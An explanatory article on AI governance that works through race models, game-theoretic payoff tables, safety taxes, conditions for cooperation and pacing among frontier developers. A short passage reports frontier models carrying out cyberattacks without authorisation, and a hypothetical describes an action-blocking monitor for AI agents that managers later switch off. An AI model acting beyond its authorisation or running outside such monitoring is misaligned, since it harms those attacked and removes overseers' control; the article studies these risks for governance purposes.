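# AI Governance: Avoiding Races, Giving Safety Weight in Development, and Getting Safety Measures Adopted

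## What does AI governance ask?

AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions that shape how companies and states develop and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. AI safety is a related technical field that works on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. If safety researchers found a way to stop a model from deceiving its users, governance researchers would ask who would have to use it, who would pay for it and who would check that it was used.

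In *AI Governance*, a 2018 research agenda from the University of Oxford, Allan Dafoe described the task as devising global norms, policies and institutions that make the development and use of advanced AI as beneficial as possible. He used "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He focused on extreme risks, partly because markets are less likely to address them on their own.

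Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a new city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI can do, what it takes to build, how fast it may improve and how hard it is to make safe, which is like knowing the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers what firms, governments, researchers and publics each want, and how they can all end up worse off by pursuing it, as developers, residents and businesses might in the city. "Ideal governance" covers the arrangements these groups would choose if they could cooperate, and corresponds to the city's master plan. Most real problems fall into more than one cluster. A race between rivals belongs to AI politics, but how bad it gets depends partly on a technical matter, how much the rivals must give up to make their systems safe.

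Later writers defined the field more broadly. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* includes local as well as global governance, existing as well as future systems, and shaping institutions as well as studying them. By that definition, a state legislator who drafts a reporting rule for today's models is doing AI governance.

### From one research group to legislatures

The field of AI governance began small. Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the centre. It succeeded an Oxford programme that began in 2017 and a group at Yale, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said the field had "almost a dozen" people. He thought governance was about two years behind technical safety, probably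 because AI researchers had seen the problem first, while social scientists and policymakers were further from it.

By February 2026 governments had a shared reference work, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts guided its writing, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

Frontier developers still make the first decisions about a new system. These are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these documents, developers describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable, typically by naming the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers. Most of this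 risk management remains voluntary. Outside evaluators test the models or audit the companies, and state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute give governments some expertise of their own.

Legislatures acted later. Tam's *United States* describes a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal bills in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them.

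### One safety technique, followed to the end

Three questions recur in AI governance: how rivals can avoid a race that sacrifices safety, how teams that build AI come to give safety weight in their decisions, and how safety measures get adopted and stay in use. A hypothetical case shows how these questions connect.

Suppose a laboratory develops a monitor for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The monitor is a second, smaller model that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that falls outside the task. In trials, it stops 95% of the break-ins that testers provoke. It raises running costs by 10%, and engineers need three months to fit it to a new flagship model.

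A developer plans to launch that model in May and expects a rival to launch one in June. Adding the monitor would delay the launch to August. If the first to launch takes most of the customers, the managers may believe every figure in the trial report and still launch without the monitor. Formal race models are meant to explain why even developers who fear an accident would do this.

If the developer had a year's lead, time would no longer be the obstacle, but the safety group would still want the monitor and the product group would still want to launch in May. The outcome would depend on who can stop a launch, and on how many staff and how much computing power the safety group has for making its case. Together, these determine a team's safety weight, which is how much safety counts in its actual decisions.

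Suppose the safety group wins and the laboratory installs the monitor. Over the next six months, it sometimes interrupts paying customers by mistake. The laboratory pays for the extra computing every month but has no record of the break-ins the monitor prevented. A manager switches the monitor off for the largest customer, then for anyone who asks. Meanwhile, other companies have read the laboratory's results but never installed the monitor.

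Each of these failures makes the others more likely. When a rival is close, a month's delay matters more, so a safety group loses arguments it would have won if its company had a comfortable lead. When one company drops a safety measure, its competitors are at a greater disadvantage if they keep theirs. Progress on one problem can also help with the others. An engineer who cuts the time needed to install a monitor from three months to three days eases the race without any diplomacy, and a law that requires every developer to install the monitor removes much of the commercial reason to leave it out.

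### What safety costs

Many writers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up by taking a safety measure. Dafoe sorted opinion about advanced AI by the size of this tax. On the easy view, developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for 1 to 10% of the system's development cost. On the medium view, the figure is perhaps 10 to 100%. On the hard view, it is more than 100%, and the task resembles landing on the moon without any test launches.

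People who agree that making AI safe requires a moderate sacrifice can still disagree about whether companies will make it. Some expect companies to do so unprompted, since nobody wants to have built a system that fails disastrously. Others expect them to do so after a few accidents have brought lawsuits and regulation, or expect the world to muddle through as it has with nuclear weapons. Pessimists expect overconfidence and the pursuit of profit and power to prevent it. The hope that companies will learn from accidents assumes, as Dafoe notes in a footnote, that accidents the world can recover from will come before any it cannot.

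The scale doesn't account for how close a company's rivals are. The hypothetical monitor is a small burden by most standards, but a three-month delay is long for a company with a one-month lead.

### Races, compute and externalities

A technology race is a contest in which arriving first brings a large advantage, so each side gains by moving faster than its rivals. Dafoe argued that competitors in such a race have strong incentives to give up other things they value, including safety and transparency, for a better chance of winning. An arms race is a narrower case in which states add military power in response to one another. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Dafoe said it was hyperbole to call the rivalry between Google and Facebook an arms race.

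He was careful with the word for a practical reason. Belief alone can start an arms race, because a state that believes its rival sees AI as a strategic weapon has to plan for the rival's behaviour, even if it doubts that AI is one. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin said this, apparently off the cuff, while commenting on students' science projects on television, but the press spread it worldwide and national security thinkers took it seriously.

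Nuclear weapons are an obvious precedent, but Dafoe pointed to two ways AI differs. First, nuclear energy was useful but never crucial, whereas AI could bring gains in every sector of the economy, so the incentive to press ahead is far stronger. Second, planners in 1946 could identify the steps in the nuclear cycle that were dangerous in themselves and propose to control those. That is harder with AI, because a system built for a harmless task can often do a harmful one.

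AI depends on physical inputs. The chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models are together called compute. Dafoe listed compute among the main inputs to progress, along with talent, data, insight and money. It is the easiest of these to count, which makes it a natural target for limits. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, would allow a federal body to require limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to frontier development.

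An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as factory smoke that neighbours breathe. Dafoe treated the catastrophic risks of AI as negative externalities that cross borders and generations. A developer that releases an unsafe model bears only part of the damage, so even an honest calculation of its own interest leaves out most of the harm.

### Two small games

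In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. The outcome can still be bad for everyone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The same game can model two developers, A and B, who each choose to be careful or fast. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

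| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast therefore gets A one more point whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to go fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both were careful. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by going fast. If a regulator penalizes going fast by more than one point, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

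The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Its table is the first table with the 3s and 4s swapped.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now does best by matching the other's choice. Leaving aside strategies that choose at random, the game has two Nash equilibria, a good one in which both are careful and a bad one in which both are fast. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Care then gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and speed gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is worse, so that the lone careful developer gets 0 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed two thirds.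 Both developers can therefore want the good outcome and still miss it because they doubt that the other will be careful.

People disagree about which payoff table fits AI, and the remedy depends on the answer. Developers in a stag hunt mainly need reassurance, while those in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a rule that binds every competitor.

Dafoe listed conditions that would make international cooperation on AI more likely, and most of them correspond to a quantity in these games. Great danger from failing to cooperate and little gain from cheating make being careful together worth more than racing alone. Trust raises *p*, as does verification, which is checking that the other party is keeping the agreement. A long delay before a cheater could pull ahead reduces the loss to the side left behind. The parties also have to agree on what counts as compliance,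 so that "careful" has a fixed meaning. In 2018 Dafoe thought AI looked unpromising on agreement, verification, exposure to cheating and the temptation to cheat. He was more hopeful about shared interest, if the parties came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence.

### Why the questions are pressing

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) recounts cyberattacks that frontier models carried out without anyone's authorisation. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Dario Amodei called for slower growth in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. The heads of six technology companies have signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire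 outside safety auditors. Binding federal rules are further off. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three bills, would take effect only after 18 months.

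## Why would developers who fear an accident still cut safety?

Developers can be more or less careful, which a game with only two choices, careful or fast, leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. No team considers any outcome worse than a disaster, yet under many conditions they all cut safety. The paper was first a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in *AI & Society* in 2016.

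### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI runs.

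Suppose team A has capability 1.5 and safety 0.9, while team B has capability 1.2 and safety 0.5. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so B wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If A had cut its safety to 0.7, it would have scored 0.8 and won, with a 30% chance of disaster. A team that fears disaster can therefore have a reason to take more risk if a more reckless team would otherwise win.

Teams also care about who wins. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, at which a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

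The maximum capability *μ* determines how much taking risks can improve a team's chance of winning. Going from no safety to complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If *μ* is 10, teams usually differ by several points, so one point seldom changes the winner. If *μ* is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can overtake any fully careful rival.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

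In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

To find the Nash equilibrium, take one team and let it lower its safety by a small amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning gives it *s* on average and losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so a win is worth *es* more than a loss. The expected gain is therefore *ε* × *es*/*μ*. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*, because its AI is now less safe by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium the two are equal:

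*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Suppose there are five teams, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and all of them start out completely safe. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 20% to 20.5%, a gain worth 0.005. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens about one time in five, so it loses 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002. The gain is larger, so the team cuts. The others do the same, and safety falls until it reaches 0.4. The risk of disaster is then 60%, so a win is worth only 0.4. Another cut would gain only 0.002, no more than the loss, so no team goes lower. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the same first cut loses 0.005, exactly what it gains, and both teams stay completely safe.

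All five teams would be better off if they had all stayed safe. Each still has a 20% chance of winning, but its average payoff has fallen from 0.2 to 0.08. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with a sliding scale instead of two choices. One team can do little about it alone. If it returns to complete safety while the other four stay at 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, and the risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%.

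### When teams know more

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Setting the gain from a small cut in safety equal to the loss now gives *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise, while strong teams can be more careful. The strongest team still wins. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability. The stronger team has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

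In the public-information case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must set its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up gives up if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as winning, which is true when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of an accident.

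Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these formulas:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), or (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) if *μ* ≥ *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) if *μ* ≥ *e* |

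Some examples show how much the risk varies:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

### What raises the risk

More teams usually mean more danger. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't, so it has less reason to take them. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

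In newer models, too, having more competing firms increases the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with fixed total resources. When those resources are split among more firms, some of them shift from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, every firm races for artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though the expected value of getting it is negative.

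Enmity makes losing painful, and lowering it always reduces the risk. With two teams and *μ* = 1, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk with no information and cuts it from 67% to 42% with public information. With private information the risk falls only to 56%, and it is still 39% at *e* = 0.1, where the teams hardly mind who wins. A strong team still cuts safety at that level because, if it chose complete safety, it would fall behind weaker teams that take more risk, as team A did, and a win by one of them would be more dangerous than its own.

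A higher *μ* also lowers the risk, since a team gains less by cutting safety. For two teams at *e* = 1, raising *μ* from 1 to 2 reduces the first of the three risks from 50% to 0%, the second from 67% to 33%, and the third from 67% to 42%. As *μ* approaches zero, capability hardly affects who wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons why AI companies hurry: the prize for arriving first, and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Gan compared a race among three companies with a common rule on how much compute they put into research. If a race at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If the chance is 25%,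 it closes 69%. These shares depend on which reason is removed first, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% and 44% of the gap. The figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of real risk, but they suggest that making companies pay for the harm they cause might leave much of the race in place.

### Why knowing less can be safer

The model's most surprising result is that teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are never in more danger than teams that know something. Teams that know nothing all weigh the same average chances. With more information, some teams learn that they are weak or that a rival is close, and those teams have the most to gain from cutting safety.

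Whether public or private information is safer depends on enmity (*e*) and *μ*. With two teams at *e* = 0.5, public information is safer when *μ* is below about 1.67, and private information is safer above that. The last two rows of the examples fall on either side of this threshold. At *e* = 1, the two are equally dangerous up to *μ* = 1, and public information is more dangerous beyond that.

Armstrong and his co-authors explained that private information is safer when *μ* is high because a dangerous winner must then be a weak team. That requires every team to be weak, and the chance of this falls as 1/*μ*ⁿ. With public information, a dangerous winner only requires the top two teams to be close together, and the chance of this falls much more slowly, as 1/*μ*. When enmity and *μ* are both low, public information is safer, because a runner-up that knows it is well behind can let the leader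 win safely.

This result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a two-team version, with "decisiveness" measuring how strongly a lead in score affects the chance of winning. In one of their simulations, public information was safer than private information until decisiveness reached 6. At that level, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and a team with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. If luck plays a larger part than this, a small cut in safety is a poor way to win, even when both teams can see that the race is close. Having no information was still at least as safe as having private information.

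They offered the space race as an example of a close race in public view. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried. Its test launch failed in December, and it put a satellite into orbit in January. The case fits the mechanism, but it is one of a few they chose as illustrations, and it can't show how decisive a race for AI would be.

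Having a rival's research also differs from knowing how far ahead the rival is. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish all their findings slow down because none of them can get ahead. This is one of several later arguments for transparency.

### What the model assumes

Each team in the model sets its safety level once, so it can't add precautions after an alarming test or respond when a rival slows down. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), teams move repeatedly, and whether the team behind cuts corners depends on enmity and on how far behind it is. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that competition can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also wait and let rivals do the risky testing for them.

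In the model, safety also trades against speed at a constant rate, so the first precaution slows a team as much as the last. In practice, some precautions barely slow development. If the early ones are like this, teams would have little reason to drop them even in a close race, and the formulas could overstate the danger.

The model is too optimistic because it counts only the winner's care, when a losing team can also cause an accident during its own tests. Emery-Xu and his co-authors let both teams' precautions affect the outcome. Each team then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If both teams' precautions contribute equally, enmity is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, safety falls to half its former level. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and no luck, that raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%.

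Finally, the disaster is equally bad for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that ignored safety, which has more reason to be careful because it bears all the harm from its own carelessness. When the disaster is shared, models differ on whether fearing it more makes developers more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the disaster appears in the same form in every player's payoff and cancels out, so making it worse doesn't slow anyone down. In the 2013 model, *e* measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so developers who come to see a disaster as far worse than losing have a lower *e* and take more care. The difference is whether a developer believes that its own precautions change the odds of a disaster. Fear gives it no reason to wait if it thinks a rival would cause the same disaster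 anyway.

Players may also fear a disaster to different degrees. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that democracies might fear one more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's cuts to safety.

### Can safety pay for itself?

All of this depends on safety work slowing developers down, but that work can also make products better. A model that follows instructions reliably is more useful, and customers may avoid a company whose agents cause damage. If safe systems sell better, a developer could win by being careful.

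The technical evidence on whether safety training makes models less capable is mixed. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures this "alignment tax" by the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training, and treats such a loss as possible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation research, found that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of it. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

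The usual objection to race models is that developers already have a commercial reason to do safety work that improves the product, and that competition strengthens this reason. Race models are about the safety work that doesn't improve the product. The hypothetical monitor, for example, protects both a customer's own files and the computers of strangers. The customer may pay to protect the files but has little reason to pay to protect strangers. The safety cost may therefore be smaller than it looks, but the race disappears only if customers would pay for nearly all safety work. The model can't be used to estimate how much they would pay for, because it takes the safety cost as given.

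Even safety measures that are easy to adopt may not make anyone safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, describes a safety breakthrough that every company adopts (SPT stands for safety-performance tradeoff). Systems would be safer if companies kept performance the same, but the breakthrough also lets them build more powerful systems at the old level of risk, and competition pushes them to do so. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough. Drivers who go faster because they wear a seat belt are another example.

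The exception is a company already so close to the limits of performance that going further would be too expensive. It has nothing else to use the improvement for, so making safety easier to achieve does reduce risk. Improvements may therefore need to be large to help. The 2013 model gives a more hopeful result, since halving the speed lost to safety has the same effect as doubling *μ*, which always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero.

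### Which policies the model favours

Armstrong and his co-authors drew several policies from the model. One is to merge teams. With *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and no information, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 60% to zero. But the model has no term for the power a merged developer would hold or what its customers would pay, so it can't show whether a merger would be good overall.

Enmity is easier to change. The paper suggests building trust between groups, sharing technology, starting joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and his co-authors studied a financial approach, a "windfall clause", in which developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If every developer pledges half, and each values the donations as highly as its own profits, the effective *e* halves. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective *e*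 falls by 37.5%. In their model, developers often gain by joining, provided all their rivals do too. The winner would still have to keep its promise, though by then it may be powerful enough to break it.

The model also gives a reason to prefer technical paths on which cutting corners brings little advantage. The authors thought people could do little to change *μ* for a given technology but could direct research towards safer approaches. They suggested sharing more information where *μ* and enmity are both low and keeping more secret where either is high, but warned that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

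Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for AI, so the percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting the chance of a disaster. The equilibrium also assumes that teams calculate their interests correctly, which can be tested in experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The model's authors hoped that friendlier teams might agree to take more care than the equilibrium predicts. But a race with a single move is over before anyone can respond to a team that breaks such an agreement.

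## When can rivals slow down without being forced to?

Companies that compete for years can reward a careful rival and retaliate against a reckless one, which the teams in the 2013 model can't do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked when a company would do its share of safety work on the understanding that its rivals would do theirs, while still competing with them on everything else.

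### Five conditions for cooperation

They identified five conditions that make a developer more willing to cooperate. Each corresponds to a payoff in the stag hunt or to *p*, the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will be careful.

| Condition | Meaning for a developer | Change in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It expects its rival to be careful | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | It gains a lot if both are careful | The 4 rises |
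| Low exposure | It loses little if it alone is careful | The 1 rises |
| Low advantage | It gains little by cheating a careful rival | The 3 falls |
| Shared downside | It does badly if both are fast | The 2 falls |

In the original game, a developer does better by being careful if *p* is above 50%. If a regulator fines fast developers half a point, their payoffs of 3 and 2 fall to 2.5 and 1.5, and *p* only has to exceed 25%.

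The conditions affect one another. If care becomes more profitable for one company, its rivals have more reason to expect it to be careful. A company that visibly trusts a rival also gives that rival a reason to trust it back, and distrust spreads in the same way. A company's openness about its intentions and actions therefore affects whether others will cooperate with it.

Cooperation is hardest when two companies are neck and neck, because each has more to gain by cheating and knows this about the other.

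In most industries, customers, courts and regulators already make carelessness expensive. Askell and colleagues thought this was the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't judge how risky a model is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Companies can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This may be because a government regulator monitors the institute's work and can impose penalties.

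Repeated dealings help too. A company that cheats may lose its rivals' cooperation later, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. But if AI advances very quickly, the contest may end after one round. Companies can also neglect safety without meaning to, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a rival has broken it.

### A race against a rising threshold

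*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a formal model of a contest between two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

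While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from having capabilities above the threshold, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In this model, firms pace by moving at speed *g* when they are level with the threshold.

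Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*. If both pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and they face no danger. If both race forever, their profits grow at *α* − *β* but could end at any moment. For each unit of today's profit, the two paths are worth:

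pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth more when *λ* is above (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, so the cut-off is 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.34, so both firms would rather pace. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.43, so both would rather race.

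### Why firms might race even when both prefer to pace

This calculation compares what the firms get if they act together. Predicting what each would do on its own requires knowing how its rival would respond.

Below the cut-off, no promise to pace forever can last. A firm that races forever is always at the frontier, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same danger as if both firms raced, and it earns at least as much. It is therefore guaranteed at least the payoff from both firms racing, which below the cut-off is higher than the payoff from pacing.

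Above the cut-off, pacing is an equilibrium. If one firm speeds up, the other sees it and speeds up too. The first firm never builds a lead, and it ends up in a race that is worth less to it than pacing.

Racing can also be an equilibrium. If a firm is tied with a rival that always races, slowing down achieves nothing, because the rival crosses the threshold anyway. A firm with a small lead can keep the frontier safe by pacing, but only until its rival catches up. This costs it (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth, more than if both firms paced, because its rival isn't slowing down. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1.0 in the example. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that is 0.1 ahead gets 0.340 by pacing until its rival catches up and 0.345 by racing at once.

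| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

Between the two cut-offs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice. Below the lower cut-off, they have no shared wish to slow down, although the public might want them to. The model includes only the profits a firm would lose in a disaster. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to slow down.

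Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If *g* were 0.9, the cut-offs would be 0.1 and 0.2. But faster research doesn't guarantee pacing. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some hazards, however close *g* comes to 1. Patient firms are more willing to pace in that case because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

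If safety has fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even when its rival is willing to slow down, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. By this logic, developers would find it easier to agree on a pace before capabilities have moved far beyond what safety research can handle.

### When capabilities are hidden

A firm can respond at once only if it can see its rival's progress, but AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when it is deployed, which is also when its profits and dangers begin.

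A cheat can now race unseen throughout the lag. By the time its rival responds, the cheat has a lead that the rival can't close while both race. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing lasts only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. These units don't correspond to months, but the difference between the limits shows how much the tolerable lag depends on the hazard. If the hazard is above the upper cut-off, pacing can last with any lag, and if it is below the lower one, pacing can't last at all.

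Secrecy can therefore bring back the prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms would prefer to slow down but each gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, which would shorten the lag before a rival can respond. They could do this through, for instance, an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems.

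### Does transparency help?

In the 2026 model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and expecting this response gives the rival a reason not to cheat. This is compatible with the 2013 model, which seems to support the opposite conclusion because information never makes its teams safer than complete ignorance does. A team in that model that learns its rival is close can only decide how much safety to sacrifice.

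Transparency is therefore most useful when developers already have some agreement or shared expectation to protect, because secrecy would let a developer break it unnoticed. Without such an agreement or expectation, news that the race is close may make everyone hurry.

Whether rivals slow down may also depend on what developers reveal. An evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed speed without describing what its newest system can do. That might reassure rivals without showing them exactly how close the race is, though neither model includes this option.

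### How much a common rule could achieve

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the results of racing and coordination could differ. In the model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company picks a fixed share of its compute for capability research, devotes 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge accumulates and makes later AI systems less dangerous. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

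| Companies and rule | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
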